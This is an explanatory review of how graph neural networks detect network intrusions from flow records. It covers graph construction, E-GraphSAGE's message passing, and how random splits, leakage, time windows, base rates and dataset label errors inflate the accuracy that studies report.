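# Distribution drift and adversarial attacks in graph neural networks for network intrusion detection

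## How graph neural networks detect intrusions in network traffic

A network intrusion detection system monitors the traffic on a computer network and raises an alarm when part of it looks like an attack. Older systems match traffic against rules written for known attacks. Many newer ones use a machine learning model, which developers train on traffic labeled "benign" or "malicious" and then use to classify new traffic. Graph neural networks (GNNs) are models of this kind that take a graph as input, meaning a set of nodes connected by edges. They classify a node or an edge by combining its properties with those of the nodes and edges around it. Network traffic is easy to represent as a graph because every communication has two ends.

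These detectors score close to perfect on the standard datasets. Their scores fall when traffic changes after training (drift) or when an attacker alters traffic so that malicious communications pass as benign (an evasion attack). The size of the drop depends partly on how the detector builds its graph and what it computes from it.

### From packets to a graph

*Problem space structural adversarial attacks for Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Venturi, Stabili and Marchetti, 2024) describes the usual set-up. A company network connects to the internet through a border router, which forwards packets to a flow exporter. The exporter groups the packets that belong to one communication and writes a one-line summary of them, called a flow record or flow. NetFlow is a common format for these records. A graph generator then turns a batch of flows into a graph, which the GNN classifies.

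A flow contains the addresses and ports at both ends, the protocol, the duration, and the number of bytes and packets, but not the contents of the packets. A port is a number that identifies which program on a machine should receive a packet. *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks* (Galli, Venturi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a flow from 109.80.75.71:36457 to 147.32.84.188:8080, with the port after the colon. A modern exporter can produce a flow from a single packet, as Venturi and colleagues point out, so a failed connection attempt is recorded too.

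The graph generator can only use flows that the exporter has already produced. Each graph covers a period of traffic called the time window, whose length is a design choice. Venturi and colleagues build one graph from an entire test set. At the other extreme, *MalMoE* (2026) presents an encrypted-traffic detector that can classify a flow as soon as the router reports it.

### Why judge flows together

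In a port scan, one machine tries many ports on another to find out which services run there. Each attempt produces a short flow with few bytes, much like the flow from a mistyped address or a dropped connection. In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, many machines flood one target, and any single machine may send only ordinary web requests. In both cases, the evidence of the attack is in the flows taken together, which a detector that receives one record at a time does not have.

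Pujol-Perich, Suárez-Varela and colleagues (2021) make this argument for GNNs in *Unveiling the potential of Graph Neural Networks for robust Intrusion Detection*, but their benchmark results give it less support than one might expect. They compared their GNN with a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees that judges each flow alone, on the CIC-IDS2017 dataset. Both models had F1 scores of 0.99 on port scans and DDoS attacks (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed attacks and false alarms). They attribute this to overfitting, in which the flow-by-flow models rely on incidental properties of the recorded attacks, such as average packet size, that an attacker could easily change. That may well be right, but the scores could also be this high because one flow record is often enough to recognise these particular attacks.

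### Flow graphs and line graphs

The most direct way to represent traffic as a graph is a flow graph. Each node is an endpoint, and each edge is a flow with its measured properties (features) attached. A graph neural network detects intrusions in this graph by classifying the edges.

Most GNNs, however, attach features to nodes. The line graph works around this. To convert a flow graph into a line graph:

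1. Make one node for every flow, and put the flow's features on that node.
2. Link two nodes whenever their flows share an endpoint.

Detection now means classifying nodes.

In a small example scan, machine A probes ports 22, 80 and 443 on server V, which gives flows f1, f2 and f3. Meanwhile, an ordinary customer, B, loads a page from V's port 443, which gives f4. What the two graphs look like depends on whether an endpoint is an IP address or an IP address together with a port, a detail that papers often mention only in passing.

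| What an endpoint is | Nodes in the flow graph | Links in the line graph |
|---|---|---|
| IP address | A, B, V | all six pairs of flows |
| Address and port; A sends every probe from port 40000 | A:40000, B:51000, V:22, V:80, V:443 | f1–f2, f1–f3, f2–f3, f3–f4 |
| Address and port; A uses a new source port each time | A:40001, A:40002, A:40003, B:51000, V:22, V:80, V:443 | f3–f4 |

The traffic is practically the same in all three rows, but the scan forms a different graph in each. If the nodes are IP addresses, the scan is three parallel edges between A and V. If the nodes include ports and the source port is fixed, it is a star around A:40000. If each probe uses a new source port, the scan becomes three edges that share no nodes, and the only link in the line graph joins one of the probes to an innocent customer's visit.

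Line graphs also get big. An endpoint with $d$ flows becomes $d(d-1)/2$ links, so a server with 1,000 flows contributes 499,500 of them.

Pujol-Perich and colleagues use a hybrid called a host-connection graph. Hosts and flows are both nodes, and each flow has one edge to its source host and one to its destination. The model can then learn a vector for every flow without a huge number of edges, but it needs a custom architecture that handles the two kinds of node differently.

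### E-GraphSAGE

Most attack and defence experiments on these detectors use the model that Lo, Layeghy and colleagues (2021) introduced in *E-GraphSAGE*. It adapts GraphSAGE, a general-purpose GNN, to graphs whose information is stored on the edges.

Nearly all GNNs share a basic step called message passing. *A Survey of Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks for Cybersecurity Anomaly Detection* (Jiang, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) gives its general form, in which each node aggregates its neighbours' vectors, then uses the result to update its own. Each repetition is a layer, and a node's final vector is its embedding. E-GraphSAGE defines these steps as follows.

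**Start.** Every node $v$ gets the same vector of ones, as long as the list of flow features:

$$h_v^0 = (1, 1, \dots, 1)$$

Since all nodes start out identical, the model has no way to memorise that a particular address is bad.

**Aggregate.** In layer $k$, each node averages the features of the flows that touch it, or of a random sample of them. With $E(v)$ for that set of flows and $e_{uv}$ for the features of a flow between $u$ and $v$:

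$$h_{N(v)}^k = \frac{1}{|E(v)|} \sum_{uv \in E(v)} e_{uv}^{k-1}$$

**Update.** The node joins its previous vector end to end with this average (written $\Vert$), multiplies the result by a weight matrix $W^k$ that training has set, and applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$. Here $\sigma$ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

$$h_v^k = \sigma\left(W^k \left[h_v^{k-1} \,\Vert\, h_{N(v)}^k\right]\right)$$

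**Read out.** After the last layer, $K$, the embedding of a flow is the embeddings of its two endpoints, end to end:

$$z_{uv} = \left[h_u^K \,\Vert\, h_v^K\right]$$

A final classifier turns $z_{uv}$ into a verdict. The standard version has two layers.

Now the scan again, with address-port nodes and the fixed source port. Suppose that each flow has only two features, duration and bytes, scaled to small numbers: f1 = (0.02, 0.06), f2 = (0.01, 0.03), f3 = (0.03, 0.03), and the customer's visit f4 = (0.41, 0.77). Node A:40000 touches f1, f2 and f3, so its average is (0.02, 0.04). Joined to the starting vector, that gives (1, 1, 0.02, 0.04). With an invented weight matrix

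$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.2 & 1 & 2 \\ -0.5 & 0.2 & 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

the first row yields 0.5 − 0.2 + 0.02 + 0.08 = 0.40. The second yields −0.5 + 0.2 + 0.06 + 0.04 = −0.20, which ReLU turns into 0. So the one-layer embedding of A:40000 is (0.40, 0).

Node V:443 received one probe and the customer's visit. Its average is (0.22, 0.40) and its embedding is (1.32, 0.76). The embedding of the probe f3 is therefore (0.40, 0, 1.32, 0.76). The embedding of f1, whose destination V:22 received only the probe, is (0.40, 0, 0.44, 0). The two embeddings have the same left half because the probes share a source, and different right halves because the customer was also using f3's destination port.

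Some consequences follow directly from the formulas:

- The average doesn't count. A machine that sends 3,000 identical probes gets the same vector as a machine that sends three. What gives a scanner away is that all its flows are alike, so nothing pulls the average back towards normal traffic.
- A flow's own features reach its embedding only through the two averages. At an endpoint with 500 flows, each flow supplies one five-hundredth of the average.
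- Two flows in the same direction between the same two nodes get exactly the same embedding. If nodes are address-port pairs, that seldom matters. If nodes are IP addresses, a compromised machine's malicious and harmless flows to one server become indistinguishable.

Accounts of E-GraphSAGE's aggregation step also differ. *Anomal-E* (Caville, Lo and colleagues, 2022) restates the model with each neighbour's node vector attached to the flow features before averaging. This lets a second layer bring in information from flows two steps away. If the neighbour vectors are left out and the flow features stay fixed between layers, the second layer averages the same flows as the first.

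### The other detectors

LineGraphSAGE is ordinary GraphSAGE on a line graph. It starts with each flow's features as that flow's vector, then updates the vector using the average of the vectors of linked flows. Unlike E-GraphSAGE, it therefore keeps a flow's own features separate from those of its neighbours, at least in the first layer. Venturi and colleagues implemented it for their attack experiments; earlier papers had used it only as a baseline for other models.

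Anomal-E drops the need for labels while training the GNN. Caville and colleagues take the real flow graph and make a corrupted copy, in which they shuffle the features among the flows but leave the connections alone. A one-layer E-GraphSAGE computes embeddings for both graphs. The average of the real flow embeddings, squeezed through a sigmoid function, serves as a summary $s$ of the whole graph, and a small scoring function learns to give high scores to real flows and low scores to corrupted ones:

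$$D(z_{uv}, s) = \sigma\left(z_{uv}^{\top} w\, s\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid and $w$ is a learned weight matrix. To do well at this, the GNN has to learn which features normally occur where in the graph. The embeddings then go to a standard anomaly detector, and Caville and colleagues tried four of these.

The gains were uneven. On one dataset, with no attacks in the training data, a histogram-based anomaly detector caught 80% of malicious flows from the embeddings, against 58% from raw features. An isolation forest, which looks for points that are easy to separate from the rest, caught 69% from the embeddings, down from 81%, but its overall accuracy rose from 90% to 98%, which means it raised far fewer false alarms. Removing attacks from the training data requires someone to know which flows are attacks, so this version is not entirely label-free. Both detectors caught more (95%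 and 99%) when attacks made up 4% of the training data.

Jahin, Soudeep and colleagues (2025), in *CAGN-GAT Fusion*, combine two ideas. The first is attention: instead of a plain average, a node computes a weight for each neighbour, with weights that add up to one, and training determines which neighbours get more. The second is contrastive learning, which adds a term to the training objective that pulls the embeddings of same-class nodes together and pushes those of different classes apart:

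$$L = \sum_{(i,j) \in P} \left(1 - \cos(h_i, h_j)\right) + \sum_{(i,j) \in N} \max\left(0, \cos(h_i, h_j) - \delta\right)$$

$P$ contains pairs from the same class, $N$ contains pairs from different classes, and $\delta$ is the similarity below which a pair in $N$ adds nothing to the loss. One branch of the model uses attention alone, another adds the contrastive term, and the final embedding is a weighted sum of their outputs.

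Jahin and colleagues use an unusual graph whose nodes are traffic records instead of communicating machines. They link two records when their features are similar enough, so a scan shows up as a cluster of similar records, regardless of who sent them. Jahin and colleagues tested on samples of only 5,000 records per dataset.

### New machines, and what counts as a node

Some graph methods, called transductive, learn a separate vector for each node in one fixed graph. Caville and colleagues describe an earlier intrusion detector of this type that used DeepWalk, which learns node vectors from random walks through the graph. Such a detector has no vector for an address or port that was missing from the training data. These appear constantly on a real network, for example when a visitor's laptop joins the wifi or a browser opens a connection from a port it has never used.

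An inductive model instead learns a procedure for computing embeddings. E-GraphSAGE's weight matrices apply to any node that has flows, including nodes in a graph from another network. Venturi and colleagues therefore test only inductive models. A model that can compute an embedding for a new machine may still misclassify that machine's traffic, particularly under drift.

Using address-port pairs as nodes increases the need for induction because the graph has more nodes. In Venturi and colleagues' test graph for the Neris botnet, 13,755 of the 216,225 nodes count as compromised. A node counts as compromised if its IP address is the source of any malicious flow, so each port that an infected machine uses adds another compromised node.

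The main studies use different kinds of graph, which matters for both drift and attacks. *REAL-IoT* (Zhan, Zhou and Haddadi, 2025) tested E-GraphSAGE, Anomal-E and CAGN-GAT Fusion on a common graph to compare them fairly, so two of the three ran on a different kind of graph from the one their designers had used.

| Study | What a node stands for |
|---|---|
| Lo and colleagues (E-GraphSAGE) | Address and port, with source addresses replaced at random |
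| Venturi and colleagues (E-GraphSAGE, LineGraphSAGE) | Address and port; in the line graph, a flow |
| Galli and colleagues (E-GraphSAGE) | Address and port |
| Caville and colleagues (Anomal-E) | IP address; they delete the ports |
| Pujol-Perich and colleagues | IP address, plus one node per flow |
| Jahin and colleagues (CAGN-GAT Fusion) | A traffic record |
| Zhan and colleagues (three models) | IP address |

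E-GraphSAGE's original tests replaced source addresses with random ones, which stops the model from identifying attacks by the attacker's address. The replacement may also hide the outgoing half of a scan's pattern, because a scanner's flows no longer share a source node if every flow gets its own random address.

### Metrics and datasets

Call a malicious flow that the detector flags a true positive (TP) and one that it misses a false negative (FN). A benign flow that it flags is a false positive (FP), and a benign flow that it leaves alone is a true negative (TN). Then:

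- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of alarms that are right.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of malicious flows that the detector flags. Intrusion detection papers often call this the detection rate.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It always lies between the two.
- False-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of benign flows that set off an alarm.

If a test set has 1,000 malicious and 10,000 benign flows, and a detector flags 950 of the malicious ones and 100 of the benign ones, its recall is 0.95, its false-positive rate is 1%, its precision is 0.90 and its F1 is 0.93. On a network with a million benign flows for the same 1,000 malicious ones, the same recall and false-positive rate would produce 10,000 false alarms and reduce precision to 0.09.

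Papers also average F1 over classes in different ways. Caville and colleagues use macro F1, which gives each class equal weight. Zhan and colleagues use weighted F1, which gives larger classes more weight, so a good score on plentiful benign traffic can keep the average high despite a bad score on rare attacks.

Most of the results come from tests on five datasets. In dataset names, the prefix "NF" means a version in NetFlow format, and "v2" means the later edition with 43 standard features. Because the v2 versions share these features, a researcher can train a model on one and test it on another.

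| Dataset | Traffic | Attacks | Malicious share | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTU-13 | Medium-sized network | Botnets, including Neris, Rbot, Virut, Menti and Murlo | About 1 in 11 as prepared for the attack tests | Venturi and colleagues |
| ToN-IoT | Internet-of-things devices | Denial of service, scanning, ransomware, backdoors, injection and others | About 1 in 11 as prepared for the attack tests | Venturi and colleagues |
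| NF-UNSW-NB15-v2 | Generated in a laboratory | Nine types, including exploits, fuzzers and worms | 4% of 2.4 million flows | Caville and colleagues |
| NF-BoT-IoT-v2 | Smart-home testbed | Denial of service, reconnaissance, data theft | About 99.7% | Zhan and colleagues |
| NF-CSE-CIC-IDS2018-v2 | Enterprise network | Six types, including brute force, infiltration and web attacks | 12% of 18.9 million flows | Caville and colleagues |

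The share of malicious flows ranges from 4% in NF-UNSW-NB15-v2 to about 99.7% in NF-BoT-IoT-v2, so plain accuracy is nearly useless for comparison. A program that labels every flow benign is 96% accurate on the first dataset and about 0.3% accurate on the second.

Venturi and colleagues trained a separate classifier to distinguish each type of attack from benign traffic. On unaltered traffic, they report average F1 scores of 0.942 on CTU-13 and 0.978 on ToN-IoT for E-GraphSAGE, and 0.951 and 0.986 for LineGraphSAGE. They conclude that LineGraphSAGE is slightly better on both datasets, but this looks doubtful for CTU-13. For the Virut botnet, they give LineGraphSAGE a precision of 0.933, a recall of 0.882 and an F1 of 0.991. This F1 must be wrong, because F1 cannot be higher than both precision and recall. Recomputing it gives about 0.907, which lowers LineGraphSAGE's CTU-13 average to roughly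 0.935, just below E-GraphSAGE's.

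## How test design inflates measured accuracy

Researchers test a detector by training it on one part of a set of recorded traffic and scoring it on the rest. The score predicts performance on a live network only if the test resembles live use, where the model has been trained on past traffic and has to classify new flows soon after they arrive. In *Practical Evaluation of Graph Neural Networks in Network Intrusion Detection*, Venturi, Pellegrini and colleagues (2023) point out that tests often differ from live use because researchers assign flows to the training and test sets at random and build one graph from the entire test set. *E-GraphSAGE* did both in its original tests.

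### Random splits

A random split of records, such as 80% for training and 20% for testing, is harmless when the records are independent, because the two sets have the same statistics and no test record contains information about a particular training record. Network flows are not independent, and a graph makes their dependence part of the model's input.

Splitting flows into training and test sets makes the graph sparser. If a scanner sends 100 probes from one endpoint, an 80/20 split puts about 80 of them in the training graph and 20 in the test graph. Line graphs lose more, because a link remains only if both of its flows are in the same set. The test graph keeps 20% of the flows but only about 4% of the links (0.2 × 0.2), while the training graph keeps 64%. The model is therefore trained and tested on graphs of different densities, neither of which matches the network's.

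Test design can also inflate accuracy through leakage, where information about the test set reaches the model during training. Attack tools send many near-identical flows within minutes. If flows are split 80/20 at random, an attack of only ten flows has an 89% chance of appearing in both the training and test sets ($1 - 0.8^{10} - 0.2^{10}$), and an attack of 1,000 flows is practically certain to. The model can then score well by recognising the particular attack it trained on. Exact duplicates make this worse. Zhan and colleagues list redundant records among the known faults of KDD Cup 1999, a dataset still used to test graph detectors as recent as CAGN-GAT Fusion.

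Thinning should lower the score and leakage should raise it, so the net effect has to be measured. Little direct evidence exists for graph models. Venturi and colleagues did not compare a random split with a date split, and the clearest comparison on network traffic does not use a graph.

*Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (Roy and Minu, 2026) compares two ways of splitting 3.6 million flows, most of them from 126 separate capture sessions, into training and test data. One split kept each capture session entirely in training or entirely in testing, and the other assigned individual flows at random. The study trained LightGBM, a model built from decision trees, under both splits. With ports and protocol details among the features but no addresses, the detection rate was 79.7% under the session split and 93.7% under the random one. With only behavioural features, such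 as volumes and timings, it was 89.3% under the session split and 94.5% under the random one.

However, macro F1 on the behavioural features fell from 92.6% under the session split to 88.7% under the random split, because precision on attacks dropped from 86.8% to 73.4%. The random split therefore inflated the detection rate but not every measure of accuracy. Some of the difference could come from the test sets, since the two splits may produce different mixes of benign and malicious flows, and precision depends on the mix. Roy and Minu also repeated each test only three times, and macro F1 on the behavioural features under the session split had a standard deviation of about 8 points.

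Shuffled tests may inflate scores more for models that use context. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026) compares shuffled tests with tests that respect time order, on data from electricity grids. A neural network that classified each time window alone scored 0.91 on the shuffled test and 0.86 on the time-ordered one. One that also used the four preceding windows fell from 0.99 to 0.87, so it had the best shuffled score and the largest drop. GNNs also use what surrounds a flow to classify it, so shuffled tests might inflate their scores in the same way, but power-grid measurements are very different from flow graphs, and this evidence is only suggestive.

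### Leaks that survive a chronological split

*ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of datasets from industrial control systems, warns that a chronological split, which trains on earlier traffic and tests on later traffic, doesn't rule out leakage of test data into training. A time window can include traffic from both sides of the split. Researchers may also scale features using the whole dataset, so the largest flow in the test set affects the numbers the model trains on. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) recommends computing scaling statistics from past data only.

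*ST-GAT* (2026) presents a graph detector built with these precautions. It divides traffic into consecutive, non-overlapping windows of 20 flows, so no flow appears twice, and links flows only within a window. It computes feature scaling from the training set alone.

Many detectors score each flow or connection and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Choosing that threshold with the test labels inflates measured accuracy, and is a less visible form of leakage. In *A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Zhao and Hassan (2026) rebuilt five graph detectors in a common framework and found that one of them, Pikachu, chooses its threshold this way. When they instead chose the threshold on the first half of the period after training and tested the detector on the second half, its detection rate fell by 66 percentage points on LANL, a dataset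 of enterprise logs with attacks by a human red team, and by 84 points on a version of CIC-IDS2017 with corrected labels. Drops this large leave little of the original result, although the shorter test period means that the rates before and after the change don't cover exactly the same attacks.

Two other detectors, Euler and Argus, set their thresholds from a random sample of events. *Are We There Yet?* (2025), a replication study, had already identified this as a source of randomness. Zhao and Hassan measured the variation by running each detector with ten random seeds. On a university network trace, Euler's detection rate varied by 70 points between seeds, with the same model design and data.

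### Waiting for the whole graph

Venturi and colleagues use a DDoS attack to explain the problem with complete test graphs. Attackers $a_1$ to $a_n$ each send a flow to victim $v$, at times $t_1$ to $t_n$. A graph of the whole attack is a star with $n$ edges around $v$, which is easy to recognise. If a detector builds its graph just before $t_2$, the graph contains only one of these edges, and the star has not yet formed.

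Captures in the standard datasets run for hours or days. If a researcher builds one graph from the whole test capture, the model classifies the first flow using flows that arrived long afterwards. On a real network, the operator would have to wait just as long for the alarm, and the attack might well be over by then.

Shorter windows reduce the wait but don't remove it. Zhao and Hassan replayed recorded events as a live stream for 18 pairs of detector and dataset. None of the detectors could raise an alarm as events arrived, and the median wait before scoring could begin was 40 minutes. Slow computation was not the main cause. On LANL, Argus could keep up with traffic replayed at five times its original speed, but it still needed an hour of events to fill each graph.

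### The time-window experiment

Venturi and colleagues then measured how E-GraphSAGE performs when the graph covers less time. They trained a separate detector for each of four botnets in CTU-13 and each of eight attacks in ToN-IoT.

For CTU-13, the detectors were tested on the second day of each capture and trained on the other days. This split is not always chronological, because the Neris detector also trained on day 3 and the Rbot detector on days 3 to 5, after the test day. For ToN-IoT, the detectors trained on the first day of an attack and were tested on the second. Ransomware, injection and cross-site scripting (XSS) lasted less than a day, so for these the detectors trained on the first 75% of the malicious flows and were tested on the rest. All training and test sets had 20 benign flows per malicious one, and the detectors always trained on the complete training graph.

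They scored each detector first on a graph of its whole test set, and then on graphs covering windows from one second to three hours. For every window length they drew 100 random starting times, built one graph from each, and averaged the scores. They kept only windows that contained at least one benign and one malicious flow. The F1 scores for most of the window lengths were:

| Attack | Whole test set | 1 s | 1 min | 10 min | 30 min | 1 h | 3 h |
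|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neris | 0.985 | 0.671 | 0.781 | 0.808 | 0.897 | 0.920 | 0.979 |
| Rbot | 0.954 | 0.885 | 0.935 | 0.904 | 0.794 | 0.721 | 0.954 |
| Virut | 0.954 | 0.943 | 0.949 | 0.957 | 0.956 | 0.957 | 0.952 |
| Murlo | 0.997 | 0.851 | 0.706 | 0.835 | 0.907 | 0.959 | 0.969 |
| DDoS | 0.942 | 0.683 | 0.795 | 0.975 | 0.969 | 0.967 | 0.955 |
| DoS | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
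| Backdoor | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.992 |
| Scanning | 0.953 | 0.960 | 0.985 | 0.986 | 0.962 | 0.926 | 0.869 |
| Ransomware | 0.844 | 0.593 | 0.806 | 0.826 | 0.878 | 0.858 | 0.859 |
| Password cracking | 0.968 | 0.924 | 0.980 | 0.991 | 0.984 | 0.980 | 0.989 |
| Injection | 0.958 | 0.500 | 0.643 | 0.902 | 0.944 | 0.947 | 0.952 |
| XSS | 0.986 | 0.844 | 0.984 | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.995 |

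In the first column, which uses date splits and complete graphs, the average F1 was still 0.972 on CTU-13 and 0.956 on ToN-IoT. Dropping the random split did not lower the scores, at least when the test attack was the same as the training attack a day later, but scores fell with the short windows.

At one second, F1 fell from 0.985 to 0.671 for Neris, from 0.942 to 0.683 for DDoS and from 0.958 to 0.500 for injection. The DDoS score was back above its whole-test-set value at ten minutes, while the Neris score rose slowly and was still slightly below its own at three hours. Scores for Virut, DoS and backdoor hardly changed, so Venturi and colleagues infer that those detectors probably rely on the features of individual flows and make little use of the graph.

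That inference may not be sound, because the mix of traffic changed along with the window. The whole test set has 20 benign flows per malicious one, but the average one-second window for most ToN-IoT attacks had about one of each. For ransomware, it had 13 malicious flows and one benign. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of benign flows would raise one false alarm in every 20 windows with a single benign flow. On the whole test set, the same error rate would produce one false alarm per malicious flow and a precision of about 0.5.

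Short windows inflate precision, and the losses for Neris, DDoS and injection occurred despite this. They don't inflate recall, which fell from 0.993 to 0.477 for injection. The inflated precision also weakens the "no change" results, because we can learn little about false alarms from a stable F1 at one second. The detectors in those results did keep catching the attacks, as recall stayed at 1.000 for DoS and backdoor and rose from 0.921 to 0.956 for Virut.

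The averages also excluded false alarms in windows with no attack, although a detector on a real network spends most of its time on such windows. Each window in the averages counted equally. If a window had only one malicious flow, its recall was either 0 or 1, and that flow weighed as much as a burst of several hundred in another window. Some of the drop at one second may therefore reflect the greater weight on isolated flows.

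The drop may have another cause, which the experiment can't rule out. The detectors were trained on complete graphs, where an endpoint's average usually covers more flows than in a one-second graph, so they may have done worse because the short graphs differed from their training data. A detector trained on ten-second graphs might do much better on them, but Venturi and colleagues didn't test this.

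E-GraphSAGE averages the features of the flows at each endpoint. In a one-second graph, many endpoints have only one flow, so the average is just that flow's own features. A good score in those cases means that flow features are enough to recognise the attack, but not that the detector ignores neighbours when it has them. If all flows in a DoS attack look alike, averaging them changes nothing, and the score will stay the same whether or not the model uses the graph. Running a flow-by-flow classifier on the same splits would show whether the graph adds anything. Venturi and colleagues suggest that conventional models may suffice for such attacks, but they did not run such a classifier.

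Detection of Rbot and scanning got worse at some long windows, which is harder to explain. For scanning, precision fell from 0.987 at ten minutes to 0.777 at three hours, while the number of benign flows per malicious flow rose from 2.3 to 7.7. At a constant false-positive rate, that change in mix would have lowered precision only to about 0.96. The averages imply that the false-positive rate rose from roughly 0.6% to 3.6%, yet it was about 0.3% on the whole test set. An average three-hour graph seems to have produced about 300 false alarms, against fewer than 200 for the complete graph. Venturi and colleagues conclude that graph structure can weaken detection in large graphs, but detection worked well on the complete graph, which was the largest.

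In the Rbot results, recall (0.748) and precision (0.849) are the same at 30 minutes and one hour, but F1 differs, so one pair was probably copied by mistake. The return to 0.954 at three hours is easier to explain, since the average three-hour window contained nearly all of the malicious test flows.

Zhao and Hassan found a similar sensitivity in four other detectors. They varied only the window length and measured average precision, which summarises precision across all thresholds. It fell by more than 20% from the best window to the worst in 11 of 16 pairs of detector and dataset, and by 38% on average. On OpTC, a simulated enterprise network, Argus's average precision fell from 0.760 with six-minute windows to 0.033 with 150-minute windows, but Pikachu and VGRNN did best at 150 minutes. Since no window length is generally safe, a score from a single length could depend a good deal on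 a lucky or well-tuned setting.

### Base rates

Venturi and colleagues chose 20 benign flows per malicious one to imitate the imbalance of a real network. Real attacks are often much rarer than that, and precision falls as they get rarer, as in the earlier example of a network with a million benign flows. If $r$ is the recall, $f$ the false-positive rate and $b$ the number of benign flows per malicious flow, then

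$$\text{precision} = \frac{r}{r + f\,b}$$

Take a detector with a recall of 0.97 and a precision of 0.98 in a test with 10 benign flows per malicious one. Out of 1,000 malicious flows it flags 970, and the precision implies about 20 false alarms among the 10,000 benign flows. Its false-positive rate is therefore about 0.2%. With the same detector and the same error rates, the results at other ratios are:

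| Benign flows per malicious flow | False alarms per 1,000 malicious flows | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 198 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 1,980 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| 10,000 | 19,796 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

When benign traffic outnumbers attacks 1,000 to 1, two out of three alarms from the same detector are false. This estimate is probably optimistic, because it assumes that benign traffic on a real network is no more varied than in the dataset.

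In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) use the term base-rate fallacy for the failure to account for how rare attacks are in real traffic. They recommend precision-recall curves for rare events but warn that these also mislead if the dataset contains too many attacks. OpTC is an extreme case, with malicious events making up 97.6% of Zhao and Hassan's test period. Their GIDS-Lite, a simple comparison model with no neural network, reached an average precision of 0.993 there even though it flagged 59% of the benign events.

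A fairer test measures how much a detector catches when it may raise only a few false alarms. At a false-positive rate of 1%, GIDS-Lite caught 94% of malicious events on the corrected CIC-IDS2017, 62% on LANL, 9% on the university trace and none on OpTC. At 0.1%, it caught 34% on LANL and under 4% on the rest. These results don't come from a weak detector, since GIDS-Lite had the best average precision of the six systems on two of the four datasets.

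*Temporal Analysis Framework for Intrusion Detection Systems* (Parlanti and Catania, 2025) reviewed 44 papers on detectors that take time into account and found none that reported the area under the precision-recall curve.

### Dataset errors and shortcuts

Even with a well-designed split, measured accuracy depends on the labels. Of the eleven graph detectors that Zhan and colleagues list, seven were tested on CIC-IDS2017 or its successor CSE-CIC-IDS2018, and both datasets have documented errors. Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen examined the first in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (2021), and Liu, Engelen and colleagues examined both in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* (2022). Roy and Minu summarise the problems as systematic construction errors and faulty labels, including labels based on the attacker's IP address and the recording time. Such a rule marks everything the attacking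 machine sent during the attack as malicious, even flows that were not part of it.

One of the construction errors was in CICFlowMeter, the program that turned the recorded packets into flows. It ended a TCP flow at the first FIN packet, which a machine sends when it has finished sending data. The other machine may still have packets to send, and CICFlowMeter recorded these as a separate flow. Such a connection becomes two edges in a flow graph, the second a short leftover. Engelen and colleagues corrected this in a new version of the program, and *CNS2022 Code*, by Liu, Engelen and colleagues, includes a script that relabels both datasets from the corrected version's output.

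It is less clear how much these errors raise or lower a graph detector's score. Preprocessing alone can change that score substantially. When Zhao and Hassan replaced Anomal-E's own preprocessing with a version common to all detectors, its average precision on the corrected CIC-IDS2017 fell from 0.875 to 0.605. VGRNN's average precision on LANL rose from 0.002 to 0.620.

Correct labels can also be too easy to guess. Arp and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which most attacks come from one part of the network, so a model learns a range of IP addresses instead of the signs of an attack. Roy and Minu found this problem in their 2026 dataset, where 99.5% of malicious flows came from a single address, excluding attacks in which the intruder intercepts other machines' traffic. The testers had also recorded each type of attack in its own period. Adding timestamps to the behavioural features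 raised LightGBM's macro F1 from 92.6% to 99.3%, even with whole capture sessions held out, because the date and time of day were nearly enough to identify the label.

Ports can also mislead a model. In the same tests, removing the host addresses barely changed macro F1 (88.4% to 88.1%). Removing ports and protocol details too raised it to 92.6%, which suggests that the model had learned patterns in the test network that did not carry over to new sessions. With all of these features removed, detection of DNS beaconing, in which malware hides its messages in ordinary-looking address lookups, fell from 27.8% to zero. Roy and Minu attribute the earlier detections to a memorised attacker address, but ports and protocol details were removed along with the addresses, so the comparison can't show that the address alone was responsible.

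E-GraphSAGE can't memorise addresses in this way, but when nodes are IP addresses, the graph still contains another shortcut. If the attacking machine only attacks, every flow around its node is malicious, so the node's average reflects only attack traffic. A hijacked office computer would also load web pages and fetch email, so its average would include harmless traffic. Random source addresses, as in the original tests of E-GraphSAGE, would break up this pattern, but Venturi and colleagues didn't use them because they also destroy the real structure of the network.

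Some datasets are so easy that high accuracy on them doesn't show that a complex model is needed. Arp and colleagues re-examined Kitsune, a detector made of several neural networks, on a recording of the Mirai botnet spreading through a small network. They compared it with a detector that counted packets in ten-second windows and raised an alarm when the count was unusual. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the packet counter caught 99.6% of the malicious traffic and Kitsune caught 88.2%. Benign activity in the recording also appears to stop when the attack starts.

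### How common chronological testing is

No one seems to have counted how many graph detectors have had a chronological test, so the evidence has to come from smaller samples. Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 machine learning papers from leading security conferences and found that data snooping, the use of information that would not be available in practice, was at least partly present in 73%. Ignoring time order is one of several kinds of data snooping, and only four of the 30 papers were about network intrusion detection.

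Graph detectors that look for lateral movement, in which an intruder moves from machine to machine inside a network, are already normally trained on earlier data and tested on later data. *On fair and realistic performance evaluations for graph-based lateral movement detectors* (2026) compares how six of them divide the LANL dataset. Three stop training just before the first malicious event, one trains on the first 12 days, and one trains on the first 85% of the data. The sixth, GL-GV, does not strictly separate the training and test periods. However, each detector's original score comes from a different portion of the dataset. MLTracer considers only events that involve compromised accounts, a filter that no defender could apply in advance.

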